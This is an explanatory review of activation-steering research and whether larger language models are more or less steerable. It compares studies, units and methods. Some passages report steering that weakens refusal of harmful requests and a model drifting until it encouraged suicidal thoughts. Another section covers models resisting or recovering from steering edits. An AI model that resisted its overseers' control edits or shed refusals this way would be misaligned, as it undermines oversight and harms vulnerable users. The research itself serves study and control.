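# Do the internal states that shape a language model's behavior get stronger or more controllable with scale?

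## What are these internal states, and what would it mean for them to get stronger?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Researchers have found patterns in these activations that go along with particular behaviors, such as flattering the user, refusing a request, or writing in a joyful or gloomy tone. Adding one of these patterns to the activations while the model is writing usually increases the matching behavior, and subtracting it usually decreases that behavior. Here, "internal state" means one of these patterns and doesn't imply that the model has experiences. For example, an emotion vector is a pattern that represents the concept of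 an emotion, whether or not the model feels anything.

Developers can use these patterns to adjust a model's character, watch for unwanted changes during further training, and screen out training data that would cause such changes. But many of the experiments use open models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), and companies deploy much larger ones. Whether the methods work on those models depends on how the states change as the parameter count, or scale, increases.

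### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer takes the current activation as input and adds its output to it instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the token's starting representation plus the output of every layer so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

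Because the stream is a sum, anything an experimenter adds at one layer remains for all later layers unless one of them removes it. This may well happen, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components read information from the stream and write out its negative, which clears the space for other uses. A larger model usually has more layers after the edit, so it has more opportunities to use the added information or cancel it.

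A list of numbers can also be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, with a direction and a length. Steering methods assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction. The arrow's length causes much of the difficulty in comparing models.

### From examples to a steering vector

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is a convenient trait to follow through the procedure. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one sycophantic and one not. They made two copies of each question, identical except for the answer letter at the end. They ran both copies through Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and recorded the activation at the answer letter. Then they averaged the activations over the sycophantic copies, averaged them over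 the other copies, and subtracted:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common, including the topics of the questions, cancels out. The remaining arrow, v, is the steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced an earlier method that took the difference between a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Averaging over hundreds of pairs gives a less noisy direction.

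To apply the vector, the experimenter picks a layer and adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at each token after the user's prompt:

h becomes h + αv

Here h is the activation and α is a multiplier that sets the steering strength, with positive values pushing toward the trait and negative values pushing away from it. Panickssery and colleagues told the 7-billion-parameter chat model that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked what it thought. With α = 2 at layer 13, the model called this a great idea. With α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet, citing its sugar, calories and fat. The prompt and the model's weights were the same in both cases.

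Later work uses a variant of this method to find persona vectors, which represent character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) prompts the model with descriptions that bring out a trait and others that suppress it, using 20 questions and five phrasings of each description. A second model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass on both. They average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then subtract as before. Random vectors of the same length barely change the trait, so the persona vector's effect comes from its direction.

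### Four things that could grow

"Stronger" and "more controllable" cover at least four different quantities, and a model can gain on one while it loses on another.

Decodability is how accurately an observer can read a state from the activations. Researchers usually measure it with a probe, a simple classifier or projection that estimates the concept from an activation. High decodability shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found individual neurons that tracked a concept closely, yet forcing such a neuron to fire damaged the text without bringing the concept into it. Steering with a direction spread over many neurons did bring the concept in.

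The next two quantities come from a dose-response curve, which plots behavior against steering strength. The table shows a curve for sycophancy, with invented numbers. Steering strength is measured as a fraction of the activation's normal length, and both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Steering strength | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 85 | 60 |
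| Coherence score | 95 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 80 | 55 | 20 |

Potency is the steepness of the curve, or how much the behavior changes per unit of steering strength. In the table, each additional 10 percent of strength adds 15 points, up to a strength of 40 percent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) instead measures potency as the strength that yields half of the full effect, so a lower figure means a more potent vector. If 80 counts as the top of the curve in the table, that strength is 20 percent.

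Range is the largest change in behavior that steering can produce before the text loses coherence. Some papers call it efficacy. If the experimenter requires a coherence score of at least 75, the last acceptable column is 40 percent, so the range is 60 points. The extra 5 points at 50 percent do not count because the coherence score there is below 75.

A model whose curve was twice as wide but otherwise the same would have half the potency and the same range. If the rise were as steep as in the original curve but the text broke down just past 20 percent, only the range would be halved.

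Real curves have roughly this form. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived it for a simplified transformer: as α goes from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability of the target concept follows an S shape, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Their tests on eleven language models mostly agreed. They also proved that, near zero, the damage to the model's general text prediction grows with the square of α, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the damage. When α is very large, the added vector outweighs everything else in the stream, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. When a judge scores the finished text, the trait score often falls again at these high strengths, a decline that the last column of the table imitates. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports such a rise and fall across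 50 behaviors, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise reports the best balance of trait, instruction following and fluency at moderate strengths.

Range depends on how much damage the experimenter will accept. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures the largest behavioral gain possible without lowering accuracy by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Of 56 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction, 32 had no usable setting under the 1-point limit, but all had one under the 5-point limit. Range can also differ between increasing a behavior and reducing it. Under the 3-point limit, Raj's steered models wrote answers that averaged 2.77 on a sycophancy scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.29 without steering and 1.35 with steering in reverse. There was about twice as much room to reduce sycophancy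 as to increase it.

The fourth quantity is stability, meaning how little a state or trait changes when nobody is trying to change it. A long conversation or a reworded prompt can change it without any steering vector. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) followed a 70-billion-parameter model through a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model's activations moved steadily away from those of its usual assistant character, and it ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Stability is desirable in a deployed model, but it may conflict with potency, because a model that resists accidental changes might also resist deliberate ones.

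### The usual measure and its unit

Studies that compare models often reduce the whole curve to one number. The usual one comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They gave models two-option questions and subtracted the raw score for the other answer from the raw score for the trait-matching answer. They repeated this at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged the differences over the questions, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability score. A high positive slope means that the vector strongly shifts the model toward the trait-matching answer, and a negative slope means that it shifts the model away from it.

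The score is simple and worked for its original purpose, comparing many behaviors within a model. But it is an average, so it hides a lot of variation. For several behaviors, Tan and colleagues found that the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. The score also covers only one window of doses, so it is a poor measure of range. Pinto's results show how measuring over a narrow range of doses can mislead. He compared steering in ordinary chat with steering when the same model worked as a tool-using agent. In all five cases he could score, the agent setting seemed to amplify steering at one dose and weaken it at another.

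For comparisons between models, the largest difficulty is the unit. A multiplier of 1 means "add the vector once", and how big an edit that is depends on how long the activation already was. The relative strength of the edit is

η = |α| × (length of v) ÷ (typical length of h)

So the steerability score (the slope per multiplier) equals potency (the slope per unit of relative strength) times a conversion factor, the length of v divided by the length of h, which differs from model to model.

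Suppose a small and a large model both follow the curve in the table above exactly, so they respond identically to edits of the same relative strength. In this invented example, the steering vector has length 8 in both models, and activations have a typical length of 20 in the small model and 80 in the large one.

| Invented example | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of steering vector | 8 | 8 |
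| Typical activation length | 20 | 80 |
| Relative strength at multiplier 1 | 40% | 10% |
| Rise in sycophancy score at multiplier 1 | 60 | 15 |
| Multiplier needed for a rise of 60 | 1 | 4 |

At a fixed multiplier, the small model looks four times as steerable as the large one. An experimenter who stopped at a multiplier of 1.5 would also never get the large model past 15 percent, and would conclude that most of the trait was out of reach. Both conclusions would be false, because the example assumes the two models are equally controllable.

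Published steering strengths differ widely between models. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) needed a strength of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model to make the same relative edit, partly because the Qwen model ran in a compressed number format that inflates its activations. Pinto's dose scale went up to 4096 for one model and to between 13 and 77 for the others. Activation lengths also vary within a single model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that they grew from the earlier to the later layers by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. One fixed strength can therefore be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out.

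Raw multipliers can produce a false rise with scale as easily as a false decline, because the steering vector is itself a difference of activations, and its length changes from model to model along with the length of the activations. Across the sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, Wu and colleagues found that the raw vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the activation length, with no clear relation to model size. Many recent studies, including those of Moskvoretskii and Lu, set strength as a share of activation length. This removes the largest distortion, but Wu and colleagues caution that equal shares don't necessarily have equal effects on the model's computation.

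### Size rarely changes alone

Even with a perfect unit, it would be hard to isolate the effect of size. Developers release models in families of several sizes, but the models in a family usually differ in several ways at once. The larger ones tend to have more layers as well as wider ones, and they may have learned from different amounts or mixtures of text. Wu and colleagues note that the Qwen3 sizes come from separate training runs, so a trend across them reflects differences in data and method along with size. Models of nearly equal size can also differ. Raj's four models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the best layer for steering was around the middle in three of them and about two-thirds of the way up in the fourth.

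The training stages matter too. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. This model continues whatever text it receives and can imitate many kinds of character. Post-training then makes it an assistant, typically through fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by training on people's preferences between answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Lu and colleagues describe these stages as teaching the model to play one particular character. Two models of different sizes from the same family may have gone through different versions of this process, and some comparisons are between base models from one family and assistants from another.

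### Three hypotheses

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing evidence on model scale as contradictory. Three competing explanations could all be partly true, since each concerns a different link between size and behavior.

One hypothesis is that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, which makes them easier to steer. A model with more dimensions and capacity could represent sycophancy separately from politeness, so a vector for one would disturb the other less. There is some reason to expect cleaner separation to help. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared behaviors within a single model and found steering more reliable where the examples with and without the trait were well separated along the vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*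 (2026) reports more steerable concepts in the larger members of one model family. If the hypothesis is right, decodability and potency should rise together with model size at equal relative strength, and range should probably widen because a cleaner vector disrupts other behavior less.

The opposite view is that larger models have more computation after the edit, which dilutes or corrects it. This view comes from *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which found that steering had less effect in larger models and suggested that they "drown out" the vector. If this is right, potency should fall with size even at equal relative strength, but decodability could stay high because the concept would still be present. An experimenter could make up for dilution by steering more strongly, at least until the text broke down. Correction would be harder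 to overcome because later layers would counteract the edit. With correction, the added component should also shrink from layer to layer faster than the ordinary growth of the residual stream can explain.

The remaining hypothesis is that training matters more than size. The strength of a state would then depend mainly on the text the model learned from and on what post-training rewarded or discouraged, and size would appear to matter because developers train their larger models differently. If so, two models of the same size with different training should differ more than two models of different sizes with the same training. States should also change between training stages while the parameter count stays fixed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues saw such a change in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the same vectors had less effect on the "evil" and sycophantic traits after preference training.

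## Are larger models easier to steer by editing their activations?

Some published comparisons find that larger models are easier to steer, others find that they are harder, and the widest survey of models finds mostly inconsistent results. The studies also differ in how they find the steering vector, choose its strength and score the result, and those choices can reverse the apparent effect of size.

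### Studies in which larger models were easier to steer

The test with the most concepts comes from a team at the University of California San Diego and MIT. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's steering method, which uses a learning algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine. In February 2026 the team published a study in *Science* that applied the method to 512 concepts in five classes: fears, fields of expertise, moods, fondness for a place, and personas. Examples range from a fear of buttons to the persona of Ada Lovelace (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*).

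For each concept, the researchers start with a few hundred general statements and ask the model what it thinks of them. Half of the prompts have a prefix that evokes the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, the algorithm learns a function f that predicts from the activation whether the prompt had the prefix. It averages the matrix ∇f ∇fᵀ over the examples, where ∇f is the gradient of f, and takes the direction along which the average is largest. Small changes to the activation in this direction alter the prediction most. The algorithm then uses the averaged matrix to reweight the activations, learns f again, and repeats the cycle a few times. The result is one unit vector per layer. The researchers multiply these vectors by a common strength and add them at nearly all layers at once.

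To score a concept, they ask the steered model five questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether each answer fits. They try several strengths, chosen separately for each model, and count the best result for each question. If one strength works, failures at the others therefore don't lower the model's score. This makes the score closer to a measure of range than of potency, though the scoring doesn't separately require the text to stay coherent.

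*A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (Patringenaru, 2026) quotes the research team's conclusion that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The team worked with open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, and did not test closed commercial ones. Newer models have usually also been trained differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

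The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because EleutherAI, a research group, trained all sizes on the same text in the same order, so differences between them come mostly from size. Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests five of them on 23 two-way concepts, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and hot or cold. The number of steerable concepts rises from 5 in the smallest model to 9 in the largest.

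In that count, however, "steerable" refers to a form of decodability. Billa fed the activation at an intermediate layer straight into the model's output stage, a technique called the logit lens, and counted a concept as steerable if the correct word ranked first for more than 10 percent of the prompts at some layer. He measured the effect of steering separately, as the average rise in the probability of the target word after adding the vector.

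| Pythia model size | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Prompts with the correct word on top | 5.5% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Rise in target word's probability, in percentage points | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Readability rises with each increase in model size, although it levels off near the end. The steering effect is less regular. It more than triples between 160 million and 410 million parameters, drops at 1 billion, and only returns to its earlier level at 6.9 billion. Billa reports an overall increase of 3.4 times, but this depends entirely on the weak effect in the smallest model. He also added each vector at its raw length, so the relative size of the edit may have changed from model to model. The correlation between readability and steering effect across concepts rose fairly steadily,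 from 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the two largest. An experimenter can therefore predict much better in the larger models which concepts will respond to steering.

### Studies in which larger models were harder to steer

The best-known evidence for a decline is Ali and colleagues' *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, which tested one behavior, refusal, in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each question made a harmful request, such as for help stealing money, and offered two answers, one that refused and one that complied. The researchers found the steering vector by averaging differences in activations, as Panickssery and colleagues had done for sycophancy. They added or subtracted it at each layer in turn and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose to refuse.

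They summarized the three results with a curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

At x = 7, the exponential term is about 0.053. Multiplying it by 2.4 and adding 0.081 gives a peak effect of 0.21, or 21 percentage points. The same calculation gives 0.09 at x = 13 and 0.08 at x = 70, where the exponential term is practically zero. More than 90 percent of the decline therefore occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Increasing the size more than fivefold, from 13 to 70 billion, lowers the effect by only about one percentage point.

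The formula adds little to the three measurements it was fitted to. With three adjustable numbers, it can fit almost any three points that fall and then level off, so a good fit is no evidence for an exponential law. It also fails outside the tested sizes, giving an impossible change in probability of more than 1 for models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters.

Ali and colleagues did not test their idea that larger models drown out the vector, for example by following it through the later layers. They also did not set its strength relative to the length of the activations, so the same vector may have been a smaller edit in the larger models. At all three sizes, pushing the model away from refusal had more effect than pushing it toward refusal. The researchers think this is because post-training had already moved the models close to the maximum level of refusal. If the larger chat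 models start closer to that maximum, pushing them toward refusal will seem to have less effect even if the vector works just as well. However, the best layers for adding and subtracting the vector were two apart at 7 billion parameters, one apart at 13 billion, and identical at 70 billion. The researchers take this as a hint that larger models might allow more precise steering.

Deshpande and colleagues wanted to generate examples of bad answers for training safety classifiers, and they needed to know which model would produce better ones. They compared the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, on four concepts: hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity, and unfaithfulness to a source document. They used four methods to find steering vectors, including averaged differences and the Recursive Feature Machine, then added the vectors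 at all layers and tried ten strengths. The answers ran to 256 tokens, longer than in most steering research.

Their main score combines how strongly an answer shows the concept, how coherent it is, and how varied its vocabulary is. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and took the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of the three is low. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4, although their ordinary average is 0.6. On this combined score, the smaller model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 pairings of concept and method, the larger model did significantly better in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. The smaller model also did better on average when the researchers counted only how strongly the answers showed the concept, so the result doesn't depend on including vocabulary variety in the score.

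Sixteen tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about one false positive by chance, so eight wins are hard to dismiss as luck. But the tests are not independent evidence about size, because they all compare the same two models and the four methods learned from the same examples. Deshpande and colleagues also report a negative correlation between size and score in 14 of the 16 pairings. With only two sizes, a negative correlation means that the smaller model had the higher average score, which any other difference between the models could also have caused. The researchers themselves limit the finding to this model family.

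### Studies with no steady trend

*Steering Off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier papers had tried these methods on only a handful of models. One method compares the predictions of early and late layers, and the other two insert activations that represent a task. Results varied greatly from model to model. Many models did not improve, and some got worse. None of the three methods is the standard steering vector for a character trait, so the results are limited evidence about sycophancy or refusal in particular. They do show that a trend in one model family can easily fail to appear in another.

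Experiments published in May 2026 suggest a size threshold for steering which software tool a model calls. Steering worked reliably in instruction-tuned models with 4 billion parameters or more, but it did not improve steadily with size above that. In a smaller comparison, *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared four steering methods with an unsteered control in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to test whether scale changes the trade-off between steering and coherence. The main patterns were similar in both models.

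### Was the size gap a gap in method?

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), a follow-up to the *Science* study, lets us check how much the earlier result depended on the method for finding vectors. It used the same 512 concepts, training data, questions and scoring procedure. Radhakrishnan also helped lead the original study. With the original method, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 49.3 percent, and steering seemed impossible for half of the concepts.

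Much of the problem came from where the method read activations. Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the original method always read the activation at one of them. That token worked well for some concepts and poorly for others, with a score of 99 percent for moods but only 10 percent for fears. Reading the activation at a different formatting token raised the score for fears to 75 percent and lowered the score for moods to 73 percent.

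The new method chooses the token separately at each layer using attention, the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones in a transformer. Attention gives each earlier token a weight. The method picks the formatting token that puts the most weight on the prefix, on the assumption that this token has taken in the most information about the concept. This change alone raised the score from 49.3 to 78.2 percent. It also raised the score of the standard method of averaged differences from 42.1 to 74.4 percent.

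The original method labels every prompt with the prefix as 1 and every prompt without it as 0. Davarmanesh and colleagues also replaced the 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the prefix, because a prefix influences some prompts more than others. For example, an instruction to act like someone afraid of snakes will change the answer to a question about one's greatest fear, but probably not the answer to a question about the color of the sky. With these soft labels, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 94.8 percent.

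They ran two models with 70 billion parameters as well:

| Average score on the 512 concepts | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | 78.2% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| Soft labels | 94.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Soft labels, three times as many examples | – | 84.3% | 85.9% |

Both large models look far more steerable than the small one when compared with its original score of 49.3 percent. With the better choice of token, the small model falls between the two large ones. With soft labels, it leads both, and the lead is still about 9 points after the researchers tripled the examples for the large models. So at least in this family, much of the apparent advantage of size could have come from a method that worked poorly on the smaller model.

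We can't yet conclude that the larger models are harder to steer. The researchers chose the token using the 8-billion-parameter model, so the method may suit that model best. The larger models also improved with more data. Tripling the number of examples raised Llama 3.1 70B's soft-label score by almost 12 points. One likely reason is that its activations have 8,192 dimensions, twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter model's, and a direction in a larger space usually takes more examples to estimate. A study that gives every model the same small set of examples could therefore put large models at a disadvantage.

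Some of the differences in the table may be noise. As a check, the researchers tried a longer list of strengths on the 8-billion model while keeping binary labels. Only the best strength counts, so adding options should never lower the score, yet the score for places fell from 78 to 73 percent. The generated answers or the judge's verdicts evidently vary by several points between runs, so the gaps of 4 or 5 points between the models under binary labels mean little. The average in the same check was about 78 percent, so the longer list didn't cause the jump to 94.8 percent.

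The two large models, which are the same size, also give mixed evidence on whether newer models are more steerable. Llama 3.3, the later release, scored 8 points lower than Llama 3.1 with binary labels but more than 10 points higher with soft labels. Which model scored higher therefore depended on how the researchers labeled the training prompts.

### How the strength rule can reverse a trend

Davarmanesh and colleagues list the steering strengths they used for each model. They generally set the lowest strength where the answers would just begin to change and the highest where the text would start to break down. Because all their vectors have length 1, the lists are a rough guide to how much raw strength each model needs.

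| Model | Range of strengths with soft labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 to 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15 to 21 |

These figures show that comparing models at the same raw strength can be badly misleading. At a strength of 9, the 32-billion Qwen model would look harder to steer than the 14-billion one, because it would probably not have begun to respond, while the smaller model would be near the top of its range. At 0.5, the larger Llama model would look easier to steer than the smaller one, because 0.5 is in the middle of the larger model's range and below the start of the smaller one's.

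The difference comes partly from activation length and partly from the number of layers. The researchers edited 31 layers in the smaller Llama model and 79 in the larger one, so the edits to the larger model could each be weaker and still add up to a large total change.

The main studies chose strength by different rules, and they differ in other ways too.

| Study | Layers edited | Strength | What the researchers scored | Larger models were |
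|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues | nearly all at once | best of several, chosen for each model | short answers | easier to steer |
| *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | one at a time | raw vector, added once | next word | easier at first, then uneven |
| Ali and colleagues | one at a time | vector added or subtracted once | choice between two answers | harder up to 13B, then nearly flat |
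| Deshpande and colleagues | all at once | ten strengths, pooled | 256-token answers | harder to steer |

Ali and colleagues added a vector once, which measures potency in raw units. Beaglehole and colleagues took the best of several strengths, which comes closer to measuring range. A larger model could need a bigger push and still allow a larger total change, so both studies could be right about what they measured.

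Pooling results over many steering strengths, as Deshpande and colleagues did, favors models that can be steered well at a wider range of strengths. Suppose two models' best answers are equally good, but one model gives good answers at six of the ten strengths and the other at three. They would tie if only the best strength counted, but the first would have the higher pooled average. A wider range is useful when tuning the strength is impractical, but it doesn't mean that steering can change the model more.

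### One layer or many

Neither the number of layers edited nor the algorithm can alone explain why Ali and colleagues found that steerability fell with scale while Beaglehole and colleagues found that it rose. Ali and colleagues edited a single layer, and such an edit might be more likely to fade in a deep model than the edits Beaglehole and colleagues made at every layer. But Deshpande and colleagues also edited all layers, and one of their four methods was the same Recursive Feature Machine that Beaglehole and colleagues used, yet they found that the larger model did worse.

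A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that the number of layers steered matters less than it seems once the strength is right. The researchers steered the 7-billion-parameter model toward unfaithful answers at one layer instead of all, then tested how useful the answers were for training a classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best one-layer setting reached 0.692 and the best all-layer setting reached 0.697. The one-layer setting used a strength of 9.0, and the all-layer setting used 0.7 at each layer. The researchers did not repeat this comparison in the 32-billion-parameter model, where steering at one layer might have worked less well.

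Where to edit is a separate problem. Davarmanesh and colleagues mapped where each concept's information appears, using attention to the prefix as the indicator. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was mostly in the middle, between layers 5 and 20 of 32. In the 70-billion model, it was concentrated in a smaller share of the layers, toward the early ones, and appeared again near the end for places and personas. In the larger Qwen models, it was in the later layers. They then steered 25 concepts while varying the number of layers edited. The 8-billion Llama model did best with all its layers edited, while the 70-billion model did best with about 70 of its 80 and almost as well with half.

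A common rule of thumb is to edit the middle layer, but this can fail. When Billa tried to change the capital of England to Paris in two small models, the edit had no effect at the middle layer but worked at a later one. A study that always edits the middle layer might therefore find a trend with model size that reflects a change in which layer represents the concept. Ali and colleagues tried every layer, so this problem cannot explain the decline they found.

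### Which concept, and what kind of answer

In the 512-concept benchmark, the apparent effect of size depends on the class of concept. On fears, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10 percent with the original token, while the two 70-billion-parameter models scored 57 and 61 percent with binary labels. On moods, the small model did better, scoring 99 percent compared with 92 and 81 percent for the large ones.

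The effect of steering often varies much more between concepts than between models. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, Billa raised the probability of the target word by about 20 percentage points for the Europe or Asia concept and by less than half a point for heavy or light. By comparison, the average effect varied by less than 3 points across all the Pythia sizes. The ranking of concepts by how well they steer also tends to hold across models. Readability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted how well each concept would steer in a Llama model with 8 billion, with a correlation of 0.85. Deshpande and colleagues similarly found that toxicity responded only weakly to stronger steering in both of their models.

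Post-training targets refusal directly, so a weaker steering effect in larger chat models could reflect more thorough safety training instead of more parameters. This is less of a problem for a persona such as Ada Lovelace, because developers have little reason to train a model against adopting it.

Answer length matters too. The test questions in the 512-concept benchmark ask for 20 words or fewer, and a multiple-choice test needs only one letter, so a steered model has little opportunity to lose coherence. Over 256 tokens, small errors can build up and the model can begin to repeat itself. A longer answer also gives a model time to return to its task, which *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports mainly in the largest model it tested. Both effects could lower a large model's score on long answers without changing its score on short ones.

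*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that a judge model may score a caricature of a trait higher than a subtle, realistic version. Such a judge would underrate larger models if they express a persona more subtly, and overrate them if they are better at recognizable imitation.

### What remains of the effect of size

Allowing for these differences, the clearest changes with size are among the smaller models. In Pythia, the steering effect jumped between 160 and 410 million parameters and then showed no lasting increase. Tool choice became reliable at about 4 billion parameters, and the decline in Llama 2 was almost complete by 13 billion. The exception is OLMo-2, where the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion one, but that comparison includes only two models.

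The evidence partly supports the idea that larger models represent concepts more cleanly. In Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same text, readability doubled from the smallest model to the largest. But above 410 million parameters, steering did not become lastingly more effective as readability improved, so cleaner representation by this measure is apparently not enough to make a model more controllable.

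The evidence that extra computation dilutes or corrects an edit is weaker than it looks from the Llama 2 curve. Testing for dilution requires comparing models using edits of equal relative strength, which neither Ali and colleagues nor Deshpande and colleagues did. If dilution grew steadily with depth, the 80-layer Llama 2 model should also have responded much less than the 40-layer one, but the fitted effects differ by only one point.

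## Can larger models notice such an edit and recover from it?

Some steered models drift off topic and then return to the question, but this recovery is rare even in the largest model tested. In other experiments, a model's ability to report that someone had edited its activations depended at least as much on its training and the wording of the question as on its size.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

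*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes an experiment that steers five models toward an irrelevant topic while they answer ordinary questions. The 38 prompts ask how to do something, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping. Without steering, all five models answered well, with average scores between 88 and 92 out of 100.

The edit uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent each activation with a few active features from a very large set. Each feature, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space and usually a label, such as "culinary terms". The researchers picked latents at random, after removing those with abstract labels and those already active in a normal answer to the prompt. They added the chosen latent's direction to the residual stream as a steering vector at every token of the answer.

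They adjusted the strength separately for each latent until the model's first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Multipliers aren't comparable across models, but this method gives every model a push with roughly the same effect. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer at phrases that mark a fresh start, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. A run counted as a recovery if the model started over and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

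In one run, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while it was steered with a latent for body positions. Its first attempt discussed standing, sitting and lying down, and scored 0. The response then acknowledged a mistake and explained probability. This second attempt scored 75 but still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics, so the steering was still having some effect.

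Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8 percent of nearly 4,900 steered runs, while Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) each recovered in less than 1 percent. The 70B model started over in 7.4 percent of its runs, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. None of the other models started over in more than 1.2 percent. No model started over in 7,892 runs without steering. Steering the 70B model with directions made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6 percent, so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

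The researchers also told the models to stop and get back on track if they strayed from the topic. The large model's restart rate rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, and its recovery rate rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. The instruction had more effect on larger models. It led to more restarts, but the share that improved the answer stayed at about half. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of self-correction had the same result.

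### How much of the recovery comes from the text?

A model might start over because it detects the edit internally or because it is responding to its own off-topic text. To test this, the researchers gave an unsteered copy the steered model's off-topic openings as the start of the copy's own answers. The copy started over in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model on the same prompts, so off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. The copy's restarts succeeded about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the steered model, so continued steering makes a correction less likely to work.

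Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain. For 447 recoveries, the researchers compared three continuations, all under the same steering. The continuation scored 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered model, while the text the steered model actually wrote after its restart scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the model's own corrective wording is especially helpful context, or because internal mechanisms contribute. There is some evidence for internal mechanisms, since disabling a small set of latents associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while disabling random latents did not.

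Here the experimenter keeps adding the vector at full strength, and much of the correction happens through the text. This differs from the process in which later layers cancel the added vector.

### Is size the reason?

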